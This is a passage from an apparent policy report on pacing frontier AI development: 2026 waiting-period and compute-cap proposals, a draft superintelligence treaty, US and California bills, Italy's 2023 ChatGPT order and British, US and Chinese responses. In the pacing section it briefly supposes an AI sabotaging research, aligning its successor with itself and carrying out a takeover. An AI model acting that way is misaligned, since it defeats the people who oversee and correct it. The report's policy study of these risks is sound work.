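If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 30 to 45. If the model speeds research up by only a quarter, the delays are about 3 days and 12 to 18 days. METR's figure of nearly twice as fast covers all the help Anthropic gets from AI. The gain from one model to the next is presumably smaller, so for now each 14-day wait probably delays the company by less than a week. The delay grows as models become more useful for research, which is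 when a slowdown matters most, but it can never exceed the length of the wait.

The rule's effect also depends heavily on what counts as a new model. If the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, had proposed something stricter in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the US government:

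| Option | Example of the rule | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies spend all their compute on running models for customers | That no compute goes to training or research |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety work that the company publishes | How the company divides its compute |
| Limit on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models staff use, and for what |
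| Maximum risk | Less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month | Outside assessors' estimates of the risk |

They recommend starting with the simplest option and moving to the harder ones, but choosing only one of the middle two. The second would leave at most 5 per cent of compute for making models more capable. The nine months in the third are about 19 times as long as Anthropic's wait and are meant partly to delay the moment when an AI could sabotage research or align its successor with itself.

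Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on risk the best rule in principle, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but it is also the easiest to get badly wrong. Nobody can measure a risk of 1 per cent a month, and even an accurate figure would add up to about 11 per cent over a year, far more than most people would accept from any other industry. They acknowledge that a subjective standard leaves more room for government incompetence or malice. Amodei's preference for blocking models whose safety has not kept up has the same weakness, since someone has to decide how much safety is enough.

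By November the group was putting most of its effort into compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for this and 19 per cent to serve customers. Under one possible cap, the research share falls to 19 per cent and the customer share rises to 51. The company would lose less money than in a full pause, because it could sell the compute it was not allowed to use for research. It could also switch the chips back to research when the cap ended, so the compute overhang would remain.

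To make the cap checkable, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on which model. It would use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they contributed to capabilities, then publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Sorting the jobs is the hard part. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research, and much safety research also makes models more capable. The August proposal addressed this by requiring companies to publish all the code and results from their safety compute. A company would then gain little by disguising other research as safety work, because its competitors could read it.

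### How much time the measures would buy

Both posts of the AI Futures Project from late 2026 estimate how far particular measures would delay dangerous AI:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for new models | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
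| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year until the "intelligence explosion" |

The figures for waiting periods are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The group is not neutral, since it wants stronger measures than Amodei's. But the ranking makes sense, because postponing one training run does little if research continues and the company starts the run six weeks later with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay.

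Lifland welcomes the waiting periods, including the 14-day one, which he considers useful practice, but he doesn't think pacing is enough. Amodei seems to believe that a year or two of extra work could make the risk very small, while Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. None of the measures in the table would provide nearly that much time. Larsen and Dean say the year gained from their cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate something more durable.

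### What a verified international halt would require

Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race. In the 2023 debate, supporters of a national pause had no real answer when Belrose asked what would happen if no agreement followed. Lifland's plan provides one, though a government would need good judgement to know when talks had failed.

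One of the agreements he has in mind is a draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would stop advancing towards superintelligence but keep using existing, safe AI.

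The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level that Grok-3 passed in 2025, and requires monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. Countries would have to find their AI chips and move any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. The chip limit is low so that a group small enough to stay outside these facilities could not complete a prohibited training run in any useful time. At about 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

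Countries would also have to ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. Without such a ban, better algorithms would let developers build more capable AI within the limit on compute. But research is much harder to police than chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Researchers can develop a new idea without many chips or much electricity until they test it at scale.

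Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think their plan would work technically if countries adopted it soon, but that further progress in AI could make it less effective. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist. Their plan would require far more of governments than Amodei's, but it would be easier to verify in one respect, because inspectors can count chips in a declared building more easily than they can find out whether a company's staff used its latest model to design the next one.

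### Bills in Congress and California

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the ban would reach systems people already use. It also reported that Casar had called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That would be closer to Amodei's fourth principle, though Amodei wants a delay rather than a ban.

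The SAFE AI Act is the bill with the most direct power over the pace of development. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), two Democrats and one Republican published an outline on 19 November that includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues reported that the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the law would take effect in the summer of 2028, after the six to 12 months in which Amodei feared, in September, that a catastrophe could happen.

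Two other federal bills would regulate frontier models without setting a pace for AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills other than Sanders's would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

California may act sooner, through SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap research compute and impose a waiting period. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The spending test should keep the law from catching small companies as training gets cheaper. The waiting period runs from the last change to a model's weights (its parameters),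 so a company that improved a finished model would have to wait again. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, which may help explain their enthusiasm for it.

| Bill | What it would do to development | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban superintelligence and its precursors, and pause advanced development | Introduced in September |
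| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Allow limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Allow the government to block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Revised version published |
| California SB 27 (Becker) | Cap research compute and delay the use of new models for research | Introduced on 8 December |

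None of the 2026 proposals is law. Federal bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Competition with China

President Trump has been the main obstacle to a federal slowdown. Two days after Amodei's first essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He softened in early November, saying he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Yet his administration has asked companies to hire auditors, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the administration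 already does. In practice, the administration accepts checks on individual models but resists anything that might threaten the country's lead.

Amodei accepts much of this reasoning. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over China's, because Chinese projects that do not slow down would otherwise overtake them. He would protect that lead with export controls on chips. If the lead is shorter than the year or two he wants for alignment research, his plan depends on extending it or securing China's cooperation.

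Lifland and colleagues point out that an American slowdown would slow China as well. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, so a slowdown would leave them with weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. This makes it less risky for the United States to slow down first, but only while China is behind, because a Chinese company that caught up would no longer need American models.

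ABC News described the agreements that Amodei thinks governments might reach, from the easiest to the hardest. They could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. He compares the hardest agreement, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

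The missile comparison is weaker than it looks because each side could count the other's missiles from satellites and could still retaliate with somewhat fewer, whereas a small lead in self-improving AI might grow quickly. China has shown little interest so far. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published two days after the first essay, reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". A government has reason to distrust an offer to slow down together from people who also want to restrict its supply of chips. The two countries have begun with a smaller step. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't commit either country to slowing development.

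## Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, a day after the press began covering the open letter, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, on 28 April, after reporting that it had met the Garante's first seven conditions. The Garante acted under a law already in force, whereas the bills before Congress in 2026 would give the US government new powers to stop an AI model.

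The order paused neither AI development nor AI regulation. The Garante did not tell OpenAI to stop training new models, and ChatGPT stayed available in the rest of the EU. Even in Italy the order was not formally a ban. In *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, the jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023) described it as a temporary limit on data processing rather than a block on the service. In practice the difference was small, because a chatbot cannot answer people without handling their accounts and the text they type. Il Foglio (2023) concluded that the order in effect made ChatGPT inaccessible from Italy, and added that Europe already regulated AI through its data protection law.

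### The legal grounds

That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. An organisation may process personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a "legitimate interest" of its own that the person's rights do not outweigh. Article 58 lets a national authority impose a temporary limit on processing while it investigates.

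The case began with a bug. On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. OpenAI fixed it the same day, and it potentially affected 440 people in Italy. But the Garante then looked at the whole service and found four broader problems, which it recounts in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision on the case:

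- OpenAI did not properly tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information, so the personal data it produced could be inaccurate.
- OpenAI set a minimum age of 13 but did not check anyone's age.

Blocking the service addressed some of these problems better than others. It kept children away from unsuitable answers and stopped OpenAI from collecting more conversations from Italy, but it did nothing about data OpenAI had already taken from the web. OpenAI later told the Garante that over 99 per cent of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but thought OpenAI might have collected data on the entire population. The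 block could help Italians who had never opened ChatGPT only by putting pressure on the company.

The Garante also acted alone and in a hurry. Its president signed the order under an emergency procedure, and the four-member board confirmed it on 8 April. Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023), in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, questioned whether the measure was effective and proportionate, and pointed to a lack of European coordination. The leak was weak grounds for urgency, since OpenAI had fixed it ten days before the order. The Garante had a better case for urgency on children, because any child could open an account.

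### Nine conditions

The order at first required ChatGPT to stop until it complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had 20 days to reply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but it wrote to the Garante after four, met the board by video on 5 April and soon asked it to lift the order. On 11 April, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) replaced this general condition with a list of conditions and deadlines. OpenAI had to meet the first seven before the Garante would suspend the order.

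| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how it uses their data for training | 30 April | Published a policy on training data |
| 2. Let people object to the use of data about them that it got from others | 30 April | Added a form for people in Europe |
| 3. Correct false personal data or, if that is impossible, delete it | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, and kept researching how to make corrections |
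| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they register | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages |
| 5. Stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users keep their conversations out of training | 30 April | Made its opt-out form easier to find |
| 7. Ask users their age and exclude minors | 30 April | Refused under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
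| 8. Plan real age checks | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| 9. Run a public information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a short campaign that the Garante had not approved |

The Garante let ChatGPT return although OpenAI had not met every demand exactly as written. It had asked for an age gate that excluded minors, but accepted one that a 12-year-old could pass by typing a false date of birth. Correcting false statements was harder, because nobody can look up a fact in a language model and change it as they would in a database. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that when it could not correct a mistake about someone, it kept that person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether.

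OpenAI planned stricter age checks for Italy. Users could take a selfie for Yoti's software to estimate their age, scan an identity document or authorise a tiny credit card payment. OpenAI said the selfie estimates were off by 1.79 years on average, so the software could easily mistake a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old.

The information campaign went worst. OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and arranged an interview in one of them with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante objected within days, and in June it found that OpenAI's further proposals fell short of its expectations. By then ChatGPT was back in Italy. The Garante could have issued another emergency order, but shutting off a popular service again over a publicity campaign would have been hard to justify. The Garante would have had more leverage if it had required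 the campaign before the service returned.

### The effect on Italian programmers

The block came suddenly and covered only one country, so economists could use it as an experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the hourly output of over 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

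effect = (change in output in Italy) − (change in output elsewhere)

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. They subtracted the change in output among programmers elsewhere to remove the effect of anything that affected all the programmers alike.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at the use of tools for getting round internet blocks. They compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places chosen to resemble it before the ban, and found that use of the tools rose. Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* reported that Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, increased the day after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation was that programmers lost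 time looking for a way round the block and went back to normal once they found one.

A fall of 50 per cent is hard to believe. Even if every programmer who used ChatGPT had stopped work completely, output would have halved only if those programmers had been producing half of the Italian group's code, just four months after ChatGPT's release. Two days is also a very short period for measuring something as uneven as programming. The recovery is uncertain too, because Easter fell on 9 April and the public holidays around it differ between European countries.

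Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their earlier paper with a new one that had different results. They found that the output of less experienced Italian users briefly rose in both quantity and quality after the block, while experienced users became less productive on more routine tasks. One possible reason for the beginners' improvement is that ChatGPT often produces faulty work, which they are less able to recognise. Monash University's *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI* raises this problem in describing the project.

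Bertomeu and co-authors used the same event to study the share prices of Italian companies exposed to generative AI. Share prices react quickly, but they reflect what investors expect rather than what companies produce, and four weeks of prices in one country also reflect a lot of unrelated news.

The evidence that people bypassed the block is the most convincing part of this research, because it does not depend on measuring productivity. It also suggests that the block harmed users less than four full weeks without access would have. None of the studies can show how much harm a development pause would do, because people would keep the models they already had.

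### The European task force and the 15 million euro fine

Other European authorities, including those of Spain, Poland and France, also opened investigations in 2023. On 13 April the European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities coordinate, announced a task force on ChatGPT. Orlando (2023) describes the task force as a consequence of the Italian order.

The task force published its report more than a year later, in May 2024, and gave only preliminary views. Its most useful conclusion was that warning users about wrong answers does not release OpenAI from its duty to keep personal data accurate. The task force said OpenAI should still warn users that ChatGPT's answers may be wrong, because they are likely to believe them.

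The Garante went further. On 20 December 2024 it announced a fine of 15 million euros, which SecurityWeek's *Italy's Privacy Watchdog Fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's Violations* put at $15.6 million. The fine had three parts:

- 9 million euros for failing to show a legal basis for training, inform people properly or check ages
- 5.68 million euros for the inadequate information campaign
- 320,000 euros for not reporting the March 2023 leak to the Garante.

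OpenAI also had to run a new campaign on radio, on television, on the internet and in newspapers for six months. The fine was about 1.6 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023, and the company could have settled the case by paying half within 60 days.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training on personal data before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The earliest document OpenAI produced was a draft from February 2023. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a big consumer service, and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU began to use it. The Garante reasonably answered that a company must comply before it processes people's data, however popular it expects its product to be. It did not decide that companies may never train models on personal data from the web.

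The complaint about false information remained open. The Garante treated the matter as a continuing violation and passed it to the Irish authority, because OpenAI by then had a recognised base in Ireland. The Garante later lost the rest of its case because of that base.

### The Rome court's ruling

OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full sum, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's decision. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, the court considered only the first ground, that the Garante had no authority to impose the fine. It did not, therefore, decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

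The dispute was about the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which a company that handles data across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no recognised establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish company on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and nearly nine months before the Garante decided on the fine.

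The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and had to hand over only those that continued. The court disagreed, ruling that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board wrote that the issue "mainly" concerns continuing violations. The Garante took this to exclude violations that were over, but the court held that "mainly" does not mean "only". The court added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the violations in detail before deciding which authority was responsible.

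The court's rule is simpler to apply, but it allows a company to launch a product in Europe without an establishment there, wait until a regulator investigates, and then move the case by opening an office elsewhere. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, find the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warn of an enforcement gap for the launch period. The Irish authority could still take up violations from that period. But when the court ruled, no European authority except Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

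The Garante could still appeal at that point, and Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. The ruling annulled only the 2024 decision. The court noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when it needs to act urgently. A regulator could therefore temporarily stop a chatbot, as the Garante did in 2023, even if another country's regulator had the final decision.

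### What the four weeks obtained

The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the 2023 order with the privacy notice, the opt-out and the age checks, and thinks pressure from regulators across Europe helped persuade OpenAI to set up there. It doubts the company would have done any of this voluntarily.

OpenAI had started some of its compliance work before the order. It said that it began documenting its legal basis in January 2023 and had offered users an online opt-out form since February. It founded its Irish company on 24 March, six days before the order. OpenAI had good reason to describe its past conduct favourably, but the Garante accepted that a draft from February existed.

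The order made a clearer difference to children and to people who did not use ChatGPT. The Garante found that OpenAI did not commit to considering age checks until after the April decision. Before the order, the privacy policy covered only users' data. OpenAI argued that it had informed everyone else through more than 170 blog posts, research papers and other publications, but few people outside the field would have read them.

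Regulators have since won more without a formal order. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on the public posts of adults in the EU. This was a bigger concession than OpenAI's because it delayed the use of data for training. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the same authority asked an Irish court to stop X, Musk's social media company, from using Europeans' public posts to train the Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently.

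Both companies already had a lead regulator in Ireland that could take them to court if talks failed, but in March 2023 OpenAI had none, and it had not reported the leak to the Garante. The order brought its senior managers to a meeting within a week, which a letter might not have done. But an order brings a company to talks only if the company wants to stay in the market. Italy also banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose developer did not engage with the GDPR's requirements, and that ban was still in force in March 2026.

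Without the order, OpenAI would probably still have made most of the changes to its privacy notices within a year or so, as it set up its Irish business. The age checks and the right of non-users to object would probably have come later, if at all. As a way to enforce privacy law, the order was reasonable, since these gains required only a four-week block on a chatbot that many people could still reach. It did much less to slow AI down, because OpenAI could meet the conditions without withdrawing or retraining any model.

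## How Britain, the United States and China responded in 2023

Italy's regulator could act within days because it already had a privacy law to enforce. Britain, the United States and China wanted to deal with chatbots more broadly, and in the same few months each had to decide whether to write new rules. Britain put off legislation to learn more first. The United States got promises from companies, then used powers the president already had. China drafted binding rules in April and had them in force, labelled as interim, by 15 August.

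| 2023 | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | White paper declines new legislation (29 March) | | Draft rules on generative AI (11 April) |
| May | Competition review of foundation models opens (4 May) | Senate questions Altman (16 May) | Public comment on the draft closes (10 May) |
| July and August | | Seven companies make voluntary commitments (21 July) | Final text published (13 July) and in force (15 August) |
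| October and November | Bletchley summit (1–2 November) | Executive Order 14110 (30 October) | Signs the declaration at Bletchley |

### Britain puts off legislation

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. Existing regulators would apply them, each in its own field. The principles had no legal force, and the government did not plan a new AI regulator. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, wrote that "rushing to legislate too early" would risk placing undue burdens on businesses. Existing laws, such as those on data protection and product safety, still applied, so Britain paused only new rules.

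The department thought it "premature" to act specifically on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, because that might stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. Yet its own description of these models was a good argument for acting. It wrote that no single regulator's remit was likely to cover them directly, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. It also found that many regulators lacked technical expertise in AI. Waiting had a drawback for businesses too, since they had told the department that the existing patchwork of laws made them uncertain.

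The department said it was too soon to decide who in the chain from developer to user should be liable for harm. It did suggest that the government could monitor the compute used to train large models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. This was close to what the Future of Life Institute wanted. The department asked the public whether measuring compute would help, but proposed no figure.

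The government defined the end of the pause only loosely. After an initial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to require regulators by law to take the principles into account. It would drop that plan if monitoring showed that the principles worked without a legal requirement. The government would do the monitoring itself, so it would be judging whether its own decision to wait had succeeded.

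### What Britain did with the time

Ministers had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, originally meant to build British capability. They gave it £100 million in April and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it in June. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently called for a slowdown in the race to build AGI. The taskforce turned to testing models for dangerous abilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The department called the institute the world's first government-backed organisation of its kind in its response to the consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

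The Competition and Markets Authority reviewed foundation models separately. In September 2023 it proposed non-binding principles to keep the market open, such as access to data and computing power and a real choice of models for businesses. In April 2024 it found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. These deals were already in place, and it is harder to undo a deal than to set terms for it beforehand.

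On 1 and 2 November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Both the United States and China signed, which was a diplomatic achievement, but the declaration did not oblige anybody to stop or slow down. On the second day, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their next models before release. China took no part in that agreement. The summit also commissioned the review of evidence, led by Bengio, that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

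A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asked how governments could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. In February 2024 the department acknowledged the other half, writing that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI "once understanding of risk has matured". It did not say how mature that understanding had to be or who would decide.

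### The British AI bill that never came

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee, made up of MPs from three parties, listed ten gaps. For example, the government had no legal right to examine models, companies did not have to report incidents, and no authority could restrict or halt a model's deployment.

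By late 2026, ministers had become much more worried. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that if they could not adequately control a system's risks they should "not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This was advice, since he had no power to stop them. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. The measures in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) included a cabinet committee and £500 million for testing and cyber defence, but no AI bill. Britain would also try to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20, which it chairs in 2027.

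Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained why on 6 December. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he feared Britain would lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and that he thought a legal duty to have models tested before release would be counter-productive. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute, as the safety institute is now called, could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. On the same television programme, Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI training.

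Britain had delayed legislation in order to learn, and it did. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests the most advanced models before their release. But the institute relies on access that companies can withdraw, and the fear of losing it has become a reason not to legislate. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks in talks with the laboratories and the US government to keep that access.

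The government also has more use for the models than it did in 2023. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories in 18 government departments. A government that relies on frontier models to defend its own systems has more to lose if a developer withholds the next one. In less than four years, the government has developed the dependence that Collingridge described.

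Reynolds's argument would be stronger with evidence that companies would withdraw. Britain could never have dictated terms to them, since most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. But the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Italy's order gives him some support, because OpenAI wanted the Italian market enough to accept conditions within weeks.

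Ministers may be acquiring some of these powers by another route. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought a new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that reading is right, Reynolds was arguing against a power his colleagues were already seeking. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had described a government that could not agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

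### What the Senate heard about a pause

A subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the open letter at a hearing on 16 May 2023. It questioned Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter.

None of the three asked Congress to halt training. Altman repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he thought the letter had framed the problem wrongly. He asked whether everyone would pause for another six months when the first six ended. He wanted developers to pass audits and safety standards, though he expected they would sometimes find something they did not understand and have to stop. Montgomery preferred to use the time to make the technology responsible. Marcus said he was mainly concerned about companies releasing models to 100 million people without outside review, and that he had signed the letter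 to draw attention to the problem. He agreed with Senator Cory Booker that a pause was unrealistic. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said the rest of the world would not wait.

Altman instead proposed a government agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one new drugs go through. Either system could have stopped an individual company until it met a standard, so in one respect both went further than a voluntary pause. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and opposed a new agency.

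Congress did not create one. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI between September and December 2023. In May 2024, he and three colleagues published a plan in which they asked for more research money and left the laws to committees. Congress did not finish legislating, but it never decided to wait, so it is hard to call this a regulatory pause.

The delay mattered because the companies became less willing to accept regulation. In 2023 Altman, the head of the leading laboratory, asked senators for a licensing system, and they might have passed one with his support. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company releases a powerful model would be disastrous.

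### Voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110

The White House moved faster than Congress because it sought voluntary commitments from companies, which did not need a vote. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test new models internally and externally before release, protect their model weights from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. Most of the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, and companies would not be fined for breaking them. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force. There are still no federal regulations in force on most of these issues.

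President Biden made some of this compulsory on 30 October, in Executive Order 14110. An executive order instructs government departments and cannot by itself create law, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a sufficiently powerful model. They also had to describe how they protected it and hand over the results of their safety tests.

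It applied to three things:

- models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with more than 10²³ operations
- computing clusters in a single data centre able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

The first and third limits fit together. A cluster at the limit, running at full speed, would need

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days, to train a model at the limit. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, it would need 29. By watching the clusters, the government could find out who was able to train such a model before anyone started.

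Biden's order did not pause anything, and a company that reported its training run could go ahead whatever its tests had found. But the order covered training itself, while Britain's principles and China's rules covered how people use or offer AI. A government that wanted to impose a development pause later would first have needed the information companies had to report.

Like the British, Biden's officials were unsure where the danger began, so they set provisional limits until the Commerce Department could define better ones. The main limit, 10²⁶ operations, was about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so it probably applied to no existing model and cost the industry very little. The disadvantage was that the limit would matter only if the order was still in force when larger models arrived.

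President Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Grok-3, the first model above the order's main computing threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, came out the next month. As far as outsiders can tell, the threshold was in force for almost 15 months without covering any released model. Companies may still have had to report plans and large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the order.

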